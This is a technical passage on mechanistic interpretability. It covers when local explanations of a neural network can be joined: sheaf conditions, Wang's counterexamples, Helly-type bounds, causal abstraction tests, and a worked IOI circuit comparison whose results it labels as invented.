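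*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) describes a simple test for cycles. The test repeatedly ignores any account whose features all appear in a larger one and deletes any feature that belongs to only one of the remaining accounts. If this eventually removes every feature, there is no cycle. For example, if one account covers A and B and another covers B and C, the test can delete A first and then the rest. Adding an account of A and C creates a cycle, because each feature then belongs to two accounts and none can be deleted. The theorem's converse also holds, so whenever there is a cycle, some set of tables matches on every overlap but has no joint table.

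### Why a network is different

A researcher can record all of a network's activations in a single run, which amounts to opening all three boxes. The full recording is one account that contains every feature, so no loop remains under the test for cycles. On each input, A, B and C have definite values, and at least one of the three reports doesn't match them.

The same applies to interventions. Researchers can run the same input once with a head ablated and once with it intact, so every combination of input and intervention has a definite result, apart from small rounding differences. True accounts of the same inputs, features and interventions always fit together, because the network's actual behaviour satisfies all of them.

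If local accounts of a network don't fit together, either their scopes differ or at least one of them is false or approximate. Differing scopes may be harmless. For example, A and B could match on English text, B and C could match on French text, and A and C could differ on computer code. All three reports would be true, and the combined account would only need to specify the type of text. The first and third teams may also have used the name A for different directions, in which case the three reports don't form a closed loop and need not conflict.

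In *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations*, Bosca and Ghrist (2026) formalize the claim that a network's own computation always fits together. They draw a graph with a node for each intermediate result and an edge for each step of the calculation. An edge is satisfied if the value at one end follows from the value at the other.

A tiny example network multiplies its input by 3, subtracts 4, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 5. For an input of 2, the values before ReLU, after ReLU and at the output are 2, 2 and 10. Changing the value after ReLU to 3 would violate the edge before it, whatever the output. With the input fixed, only the values that the network computes satisfy every edge. Bosca and Ghrist prove this for ReLU networks by writing the steps as equations and solving them in order, which is the same as running the network and leaves no free choice at any point.

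They also started from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusted neighbouring ones to reduce the violations. On small networks, this converged to the ordinary output. When they pinned a hidden neuron to a different value, some violation had to remain, and the procedure spread it over both earlier and later layers. Pinning therefore measures something different from ablation, which changes only what comes after the ablated component.

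The proof covers networks whose layers form a simple chain, and the experiments used at most 30 neurons per hidden layer. Bosca and Ghrist say that uniqueness survives when later layers also receive earlier values directly, as they do through a transformer's residual stream, but that loops break the ordering the proof needs. They don't cover attention. The point about consistency doesn't depend on these details, because a transformer calculates each internal value from earlier ones, so the input determines them all.

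### Separation and joining

The network's values on one input always fit together, but simplified descriptions of the network may not. A sheaf makes this difference precise. Begin with a rule that assigns a set of possible descriptions to every region of the data, along with a way to restrict each description to a smaller region. Mathematicians call this a presheaf. It is a sheaf if it has two further properties:

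- **Separation:** if two descriptions of the whole match on every region, they are the same description.
- **Joining:** if local descriptions match wherever their regions overlap, some description of the whole restricts to each of them.

Lookup tables have both properties. If one table covers the inputs 1 to 3, another covers 3 to 5, and they give the same output for 3, we can combine them into one table for 1 to 5, and no other table for those inputs would match both.

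Joining can fail if we insist on simpler descriptions. Suppose a description may contain only one number. If "the output is always 3" is right on one region and "the output is always 5" is right on another, non-overlapping region, the two descriptions don't contradict each other, but no single number describes both regions. Whether local descriptions can be joined therefore depends on what kind of joint description we accept.

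Wang's 2026 paper on gluing applies these ideas to explanations of a system with internal states. At each step the system receives an input, produces an output and moves to another state. An explanation is a simpler system of the same kind, with inputs and outputs that people can interpret.

Wang connects the network and the explanation with a "judge", which has one translation from raw to interpretable inputs and another for outputs. For example, a judge might label sentences as positive or negative and reduce the network's output to a sentiment score. An explanation passes if translating an input and then running the explanation gives the same result as running the network and then translating its output. The choice of judge matters because the explanation can't distinguish inputs that the judge translates identically.

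We also have to decide when two explanations count as the same. Wang considers several answers:

| Two explanations are the same if they | Separation | Joining |
|---|---|---|
| Are identical in every internal detail | Yes | Yes |
| Share a common internal core | No | Yes |
| Give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs | Yes | No |
| Give the same outputs for sequences of inputs found in the region | Only if each region contains every kind of interpretable input | Not in general |

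The first answer has both properties, but it treats explanations as different for unimportant reasons. For example, a machine that cycles through three states and one that cycles through six make identical predictions if both always output 1. But they share no internal core, because all six states of the larger machine belong to one cycle, which can't fit inside the smaller machine.

Wang prefers the third answer. Under it, two explanations that match on every region also match overall, provided the regions together cover everything. The drawback is that local explanations that agree in pairs can fail to join into a single explanation.

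The condition in the last row matters when researchers test an explanation on different kinds of input separately. One of Wang's examples is a system with inputs a and b whose output shows which input came last, 0 for a and 1 for b. A second machine remembers only the first input it receives. The two can't be told apart on sequences of only a or only b, but their outputs differ on the sequence b, a, a. Both output 1 at the second step, but at the third the original system outputs 0 while the second machine still outputs 1.

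These results depend on the exact definitions. Wang (2026) warns in the slides for a talk, *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems*, that small changes to the definitions give different results.

### A counterexample with four states

Wang shows that joining can fail with a system that has just four states and two inputs:

| State | Output | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|
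| s0 | 0 | s0 | s2 |
| s1 | 1 | s1 | s1 |
| s2 | 1 | s1 | s1 |
| s3 | 1 | s3 | s2 |

The judge treats a and b as the same input and leaves the outputs unchanged. One local explanation covers s0, s1 and s2. It predicts that a system will output 0 forever if it starts in s0, and 1 forever if it starts in s1 or s2. The other covers s1, s2 and s3, and predicts 1 forever from all three. The two explanations agree about s1 and s2, where they overlap.

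To see why they can't be joined, follow what a joint explanation would have to do:

1. From s0, the system moves to s0 after a and to s2 after b. The explanation can't distinguish a from b, so it must move to the same explanatory state in both cases.
2. From s3, the system moves to s3 after a and to s2 after b. The explanation must again have one next state for both, and since s2 is among the possibilities each time, it must be the same state as in step 1. Call it p.
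3. The first local explanation predicts 0 forever from s0, so p must output 0 forever.
4. The second predicts 1 forever from s3, so p must output 1 forever, which contradicts step 3.

This proves that joining can fail under Wang's definitions, but the first local explanation gets one of the system's outputs wrong. When the system starts in s0 and receives input b, it outputs 0, moves to s2, and outputs 1 at the next step. The local explanation predicts 0 for both outputs.

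The explanation passes Wang's test because the framework translates a state separately on arrival and on departure. The explanation treats s2 as a state that always outputs 0 when the system arrives from s0, but as one that always outputs 1 when the system leaves. Because the two translations of s2 differ, the steps don't form a chain, even though each is correct by itself.

If we required one translation for both purposes, the counterexample would disappear. The explanation would have to give s0 and s2 the same description, because the system can reach either from s0 and the judge can't tell how. But s0 outputs 0 and s2 outputs 1, so no explanation of the first region would pass. In this example, a system that starts in either region stays there. Under the stricter rule, any local explanations of such regions would have to predict what the system does, and we could join them by pooling their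 predictions.

The counterexample is therefore a warning about explanations that researchers have tested only one step at a time. It doesn't show that accurate explanations can conflict. Wang suggests treating a neural network's hidden activations at a layer as the state. One team might explain what layer 5 writes, and another what layer 6 reads. Even if each team is right about its own layer, someone has to check that both describe the activations between the layers in the same way.

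In *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability* (2026), another set of slides, Wang sketches a more familiar example. A toy sentiment classifier keeps a score from 0 to 3, which rises after a positive input and falls after a negative one. Scores of 0 and 1 count as negative, and 2 and 3 as positive. Wang argues that the lower and upper parts each have a simple two-state explanation, but that explaining the whole classifier requires all four states.

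If the two states are "negative" and "positive", these local explanations have the same weakness. A positive input moves a score of 0 to 1, which is still negative, and a score of 1 to 2, which is positive. An explanation that merges 0 and 1 can't predict which will happen. The original four states accurately explain the whole system, so the example shows only that a joint explanation may have to be more complicated than the local ones.

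### Explanations without memory

Many partial explanations have no states. A probe, for instance, can be treated as a function that predicts a score from an interpretable description of the input. Local explanations of this kind can fail to fit together even if each one is exactly right.

Suppose the judge records only whether a text contains the word "bank". When the word appears, the network's score for "this text is about finance" is always 0 in a dataset about rivers and always 1 in a dataset about money. Each dataset has a correct rule, and the rules don't conflict because no text belongs to both datasets. But no single rule based on the presence of "bank" is correct for both.

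Wang proves when this failure can occur for inputs and outputs that vary continuously. If the raw inputs that the judge treats as the same form a connected set, with no gap dividing it into separate pieces, the regions that cover the set must overlap inside it. Agreement on those overlaps then makes the output the same throughout the set. If the set has two separate pieces, as with the river and money texts, different regions can cover them and assign different outputs.

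A gap does no harm if it disappears in neighbouring sets. Wang's example is a square with its centre point missing and a judge that reads only the horizontal position. Each set of inputs that look the same is then a vertical line. The middle line has a gap, but the lines on either side of it don't. The output is constant along each of those unbroken lines, and it varies continuously, so it must be the same on both halves of the middle line. (The theorem itself assumes that the space has no missing points, but this argument works without it.)

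A persistent gap makes failure possible for some networks, but not inevitable for a particular one. The theorem offers little reassurance about language models, because texts are separate strings of tokens and any set of two or more texts therefore has gaps. Whether local rules about texts can be joined depends on what the network does with those texts. In the example, a judge that distinguished the two senses of "bank" would solve the problem.

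### When explanations are only approximate

Researchers rarely expect a probe to be exactly right. Wang therefore also considers explanations with a tolerance ε, whose predictions are always within ε of the network's translated output. Two local explanations can be reconciled if some prediction is close enough to the outputs in both regions.

Every pair of explanations can now be reconcilable even when all of them together are not. Suppose a network outputs two numbers, which we plot as a point. Three inputs that the judge treats as the same produce the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, √3), the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. An explanation must give the same prediction for all three inputs.

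For any two corners, the best prediction is their midpoint, at a distance of 1 from each. For all three, the best prediction is the centre of the triangle, at a distance of 2/√3, or about 1.155, from each. With a tolerance of 1.1, we can reconcile any pair but not all three at once. Each pair needs a different prediction: (1, 0) for the first and second corners, (1.5, 0.87) for the second and third, and (0.5, 0.87) for the first and third.

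The number of explanations we have to check together depends on the number of output dimensions, because of Helly's theorem. The theorem says that in d dimensions, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets (shapes without dents or holes) share a point, then all the sets share a point. The theorem applies here because the predictions within ε of a given output form a convex set, which is a disc in two dimensions and a ball in three.

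In one dimension the sets are intervals, so pairs are enough. If three explanations allow predictions from 0 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 1.5 to 4, every pair overlaps, and all three allow anything from 1.5 to 2. In two dimensions we have to check three at a time, as in the triangle. Wang gives these numbers for different kinds of output:

| Output | Explanations to check together |
|---|---|
| An exact class label | 2 |
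| One number | 2 |
| d numbers | d + 1 |
| Probabilities for k classes | k |

When explanations give exact labels, checking them in pairs is enough, because if every two explanations give an interpretable input the same label, they all do. If they give probabilities for k classes instead, Helly's theorem implies that checking them in groups of k is enough, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so have k − 1 dimensions.

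A language model that assigns probabilities to 50,000 tokens has k = 50,000, so for any realistic number of local explanations, the theorem doesn't guarantee that checking groups smaller than the full set is enough. But we can look directly for a prediction that is within ε of every output instead of checking groups one by one.

By Jung's theorem, if every two outputs have a prediction within ε of both, then some prediction is within √2 · ε of all of them, in any number of dimensions. Raising the tolerance by about 41% is therefore always enough to reconcile explanations that can be reconciled in pairs. In the triangle, raising it from 1 to 1.155 is enough, but no small adjustment can reconcile the three reports about A, B and C.

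### How far the results reach

The tolerance ε limits the largest error on any input, while researchers usually report the average error. A probe that is off by 0.1 on 99% of inputs and by 3 on the rest has an average error of about 0.13, but its ε is 3. So the average errors of several probes aren't enough to apply the Helly bound. Wang also notes that the joined explanation may not be continuous, so two nearly identical inputs could get quite different predictions.

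Nobody knows how often these failures occur in trained networks. Wang's papers and slides contain no experiments, and the slides list the question as open. Javidnia's loop defects are the closest measurement so far, but they compare coordinates in neighbouring clusters, not the predictions of explanations.

Wang's results also cover only explanations that differ in which data they describe, so the theorems don't apply to two circuits that reproduce the same behaviour on the same prompts through different edges. Many disagreements between circuits are about different parts of the computation graph, and disagreements between feature dictionaries are about different ways to divide up the activations. Wang expects each of these two kinds of disagreement to need its own mathematical structure.

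## How to test where two explanations join

Theorems about joining explanations apply only when each explanation makes definite predictions in shared terms. Published circuits rarely come in that form. For example, one team may list edges while another names features. To compare the two, someone must first work out which activations each account refers to and what should happen when those activations change. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to do this. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability and a protection against "just-so" stories, which sound right but have no connection to the model's internal workings.

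### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for computing each one from earlier ones. The network is the low-level model, whose variables are its activations, and the explanation is the high-level model, a short algorithm with a few variables. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of activations and a function that computes the variable's value from that group. Some activations may belong to no variable.

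The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same result. We can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. Or we can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Lᵢ is the network under intervention i, H is the algorithm, τ translates activations and ω translates interventions.

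*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm uses a variable B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if B₁ equals B₂. In the paper's small example network, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the objects in the first pair. Both neurons are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. We can therefore align B₁ with these two neurons and read it as "matching" when their values are equal.

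An interchange intervention tests the alignment. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is "no". We replace the two neurons' values with their values from a run in which the first pair didn't match. If the alignment is right, B₁ now equals B₂, and the network should answer "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

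Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps values along a few of the new axes. Geiger and colleagues report that no alignment with groups of neurons worked in a network trained on this task, but an alignment with rotated axes did.

The alignment between an explanation's variables and parts of the network matters as much as the explanation's accuracy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network. Two explanations that don't specify these locations are very hard to compare, even if both are accurate.

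### Combining algorithms that each cover some inputs

An accuracy below 100% is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be exactly right about some inputs or slightly wrong about all of them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore looked for the largest set of examples on which every swap succeeded. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) allowed some failures and combined several algorithms, each covering part of the inputs.

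In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They then compared each layer with algorithms that store one number separately, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. The last algorithm is trivial because it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. The algorithms that store separate numbers fitted well up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the trivial algorithm did. Between those layers, the nontrivial algorithms fitted only some swaps, and X + Y was the most accurate of the partial sums.

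A combined model assigns each input to one algorithm. For example, it might add X and Y first if X is at most 3, add Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial algorithm for all other inputs. Pîslar and colleagues measure faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. They measure coverage, which they call "strength", as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial algorithm.

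The search for groups began by trying every swap between every pair of inputs, in both directions. For each algorithm, it started with the inputs that did best overall and added more for as long as the group's average accuracy stayed above a chosen threshold. It assigned the largest group to its algorithm, then continued with the remaining inputs. A lower threshold covers more inputs but makes the explanation less faithful.

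In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms at faithfulness thresholds of 90% and above. A second model evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10 of that model, at 100% faithfulness, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80% faithfulness, each algorithm covered all the inputs on its own, as did each combination.

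An intervention that changes nothing gives a baseline for these percentages. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping its value between any two of them leaves it true. An algorithm whose variable is X therefore predicts no change, so the empty intervention passes every time and gives perfect faithfulness on 50% of the inputs. X is false in the other 32 inputs, and 16 of these have no "not" directly before X, so the value after the negation step is also false. An algorithm that uses this value passes on those 16 in the same way. Together, the two algorithms cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

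Of the figures at 100% faithfulness, only the 88% exceeds what this calculation gives for an intervention with no effect, though the trained alignments may have a much larger effect than that comparison shows. A fairer score would count only swaps for which the algorithm predicts a different answer. Both inputs in every scored swap also come from the same group, so the scores don't test what happens when a value is moved from one group to another, which is where two accounts would have to join.

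### Two circuits for two word orders

The following procedure tests that crossing directly:

1. Write down each account's scope, and what it predicts for ordinary runs and for interventions.
2. Find the inputs, components and baseline that the accounts share.
3. Match their variables by intervention, whatever names the variables have.
4. Test each account on the other's inputs.
5. Intervene on shared variables where the accounts predict different outputs.
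6. Write a joined account and test it on new inputs near the boundary between the two scopes.

Suppose two hypothetical teams, with invented results, have studied IOI in the same model. Team 1 used prompts that name the recipient first ("Mary and John … John gave"), and Team 2 used prompts that name the giver first ("John and Mary … John gave"). This split is realistic because Franco and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 small cluster by name order.

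Team 1 reports a signal at the last token that makes the mover heads copy the first name, and Team 2 reports one that makes them copy the second. Writing out the scope of each claim reveals a weakness in both. In Team 1's prompts, the recipient always comes first, so the team can't distinguish "copy the first name" from "copy the name that occurs once" or "avoid the repeated name".

The two accounts cover different prompts, so they can't contradict each other on ordinary runs, but both include the mover heads and the last token's residual stream. Their baselines differ because Team 1 replaced the activations outside its circuit with averages, while Team 2 used values from other prompts. Comparing the circuits requires re-scoring both with the same kind of replacement.

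The teams call their signals "copy the first" and "copy the second", but the directions they found in the residual stream seem to carry one signal with two possible values. When we copy the value along Team 1's direction from a giver-first prompt into a recipient-first prompt, the model switches to the second name on 91% of prompts. Copying the value along Team 2's direction instead has the same effect on 88%. If we make the first swap and then reset the value along Team 2's direction to its original, the original answer returns on 86% of prompts.

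The circuits themselves transfer poorly:

| Circuit (invented results) | Faithfulness, recipient first | Faithfulness, giver first |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1's | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Team 2's | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Both together | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The last row is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because merged circuits for unrelated tasks can score just as well on both.

The next swap has to separate the possible meanings of the signal. We run the model on "Mary and John … John gave", where it normally answers "Mary". We then copy in the signal from "Tom and Anna … Tom gave". The possible meanings lead to different predictions:

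| What the signal could mean | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Copy the second name | John |
| Avoid the name "Tom" | No clear preference between Mary and John |
| Say "Anna" | Anna |

In 200 such swaps, the model answers with the second name 178 times, the first name 17 times and the name from the other prompt 5 times. This favours the first meaning. The intervention must have had an effect, because otherwise the model would have kept answering with the first name.

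In the current joined account, early layers find the position of the name that occurs once, and the mover heads copy the name in that position. Researchers should test this account with new names and new kinds of prompt. For example, in a prompt with three names, the recipient can be third, so the signal would need a value that neither team has seen. The two names could also appear in separate sentences. A compact proof could cover every input to a very small network, but researchers have to choose which inputs to test in a language model.

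Wang and colleagues found that when an added sentence makes both names occur twice, GPT-2 small usually still gives the right name a higher probability than the other name. An account based on the name that occurs once makes no prediction for such prompts, so we would have to exclude them from the account or explain them in another way. If there were a third account, we would need to test all three together, because three accounts can be inconsistent even when every pair is consistent.

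### Five possible verdicts

Two accounts can stand in several relations after these tests:

| Verdict | Evidence for it | Example in IOI |
|---|---|---|
| One extends the other | One account also predicts the other's inputs and interventions, without any change | "Copy the name that occurs once" works for both name orders |
| One contains the other | The finer account determines every variable of the coarser one, and their interventions agree | One account describes copying the recipient, and the other describes each step |
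| The network switches | Each account fails on the other's inputs, and setting an internal value changes which one fits | A signal selects one of two routes to the answer |
| They run in parallel | Both mechanisms are active on the same input, and either one is enough | Two groups of heads each find the recipient |
| They conflict | They predict different outputs for the same input, baseline and intervention | One predicts "John" after a swap and the other predicts "Anna" |

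The invented results fit a mild version of switching, in which the same signal takes different values. If Team 1 had described its signal as "the position of the name that occurs once", its explanation would also have covered Team 2's prompts.

Containment is the least troubling result because both explanations can be true. Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as a formal version of this idea, in which high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network serve different purposes.

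Detecting parallel mechanisms takes at least two interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience, in which mice had to plan a movement and then wait. When experimenters briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. So either half could maintain the plan and help to restore the other. Silencing only one half would have made the area look less important than it was.

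Researchers can remove two groups of heads separately and then together. If only the joint removal breaks the behaviour, each group can replace the other, though one may be only a backup.

### A join that fits anything

Any two accounts with separate scopes can be combined into "use A here and B there". The result is as accurate as its parts, but it adds no information about the network. If A makes wrong predictions for prompts that mention milk, someone can add an exception in the same way: "use A unless the prompt mentions milk". With enough exceptions, the account becomes a list of inputs and outputs.

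The combined models of Pîslar and colleagues describe the network as being in different computational states for different inputs, but their method groups inputs by how well the swaps worked. It doesn't identify anything inside the network that puts an input into one group or the other. The results show only that, for some divisions of the inputs, a combined model fits better than a single algorithm.

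To support the stronger claim, researchers have to find an internal value that switches the network between the two mechanisms. This value should differ between the two kinds of input before the mechanisms diverge. If researchers set it by hand and leave the prompt unchanged, the network should behave as B predicts instead of as A predicts, including under further interventions. On unclear prompts, the value should also be a better predictor of which account holds than the researchers' own labels.

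Mohapatra and Bassett edited two models so that they answered a different question from the one in the prompt. Their edit passes much of this test, although no single attention head controlled which question the models answered.

When a network treats two kinds of input differently, the explanation must identify what produces the division, even if it isn't a separate part. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which gives the absolute value of x. "Use x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones" is a correct account of this network, and the only switch is the threshold at zero in each neuron. We can still test this account by setting the first neuron to zero, which should change the output for x = 3 from 3 to 0 and leave the output for x = −3 unchanged.

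### When the map does the work

Every swap depends on the map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, and a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.

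These two assumptions explain most of the result. If every input leaves a distinct activation, the map can recover the whole input from it. A swap then mixes values from two inputs into a combination that need not occur in any ordinary run. The map can send that combination to any activation that produces the required output.

The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm for IOI whose only inner variable is the name order, much like the signal in the invented example. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random parameters, so the map had evidently learned to do the task itself. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect both before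 and after that point. A linear map was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if we accept any map between physical and computational states, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a permitted class of maps. They argue that the best way to approach questions about which maps to permit is through generalisation and prediction.

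Testing generalisation exposes at least some empty maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested their IOI map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. But the same kind of map did well on new prompts when the names had appeared in training, so testing on held-out prompts from the same distribution is not enough. The joined account in the example therefore needs to be tested on new names and new kinds of sentence.

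Allowing only linear maps also helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a simple linear map can connect a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that changes the output when the model itself doesn't connect them.

Their clearest example is a false rule that women take plural verbs. Suppose one coordinate records gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Another controls the verb, which is plural if that coordinate is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so the verb coordinate is −0.5 in each sentence. This puts the "man" sentence at (−1, −0.5) and the "woman" sentence at (1, −0.5). Copying only the value along the diagonal between the two coordinates from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence moves the "man" sentence by (1, 1) to (0, 0.5), and its verb becomes plural. Gender then seems to control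 the verb, although copying either coordinate alone would have left the verb singular.

The same problem affects Mueller and colleagues' swap test for the carry in two-digit addition. Sutter and colleagues found a plane in Llama-3.1-8B where swaps changed the answer by ten, as the test requires. But removing the plane lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The model can evidently add almost as well without this plane, although later layers may have compensated for its removal.

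They also moved activations to many points in the plane and recorded the model's answers. For a genuine feature, such as grammatical number, activations from ordinary prompts already lay in the regions that produce those prompts' outputs. For the carry, they lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. Both checks are evidence against the carry being stored in this plane, but the model could still store it elsewhere.

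Researchers disagree about how much such cases undermine the method. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and others described a similar illusion in which the direction that distinguishes the inputs has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied that a real representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions doesn't make an intervention misleading. Sutter and colleagues object because the two directions aren't causally connected. They define that connection only informally, so a disputed case still needs checks like the ones they ran on the carry.

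An intervention can also be too strong to separate two explanations. In a toy network, two rival subcircuits matched the full model equally well on ordinary, noisy and unusual inputs. Changing their nodes within the normal range slightly favoured one. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed the test, probably because the network's activation function, tanh, is nearly flat there (tanh(3) and tanh(6) differ by only 0.005). Extreme changes to nodes outside the subcircuits disrupted the match for both, even though neither explanation gave those nodes any role, so a strong intervention can also reveal something that both explanations leave out.

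### What each kind of evidence supports

Hu and colleagues propose a set of principles for drawing conclusions from experiments like these. Their main concern is that researchers often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for a stronger one. In the IOI example, the claims build on each other as follows:

| Evidence | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the name order from the activations | The information is present |
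| Changing the signal changes the answer | The network's output depends on the signal |
| The answer changes to the second name, not to "Anna" | The signal represents a position |
| The effect disappears when the mover heads can't receive the signal | The signal works through those heads |
| The same results hold for new names and sentence types | The account holds beyond the original prompts |

Even the second conclusion needs care, because an intervention also disturbs the rest of the system. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing, partly by disturbing other regions, while permanent damage to the same region caused only temporary problems. Ablating part of a neural network may likewise give its later layers values that they never receive in normal use, although the network can't recover over several days as the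 birds did.

The choice of units is also a hypothesis, and Hu and colleagues recommend revisiting it after the other tests. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Two circuits that don't join when described head by head might still join when described as operations on a shared subspace. The new description would need its own map and would have to pass the same tests on inputs not used to build it.
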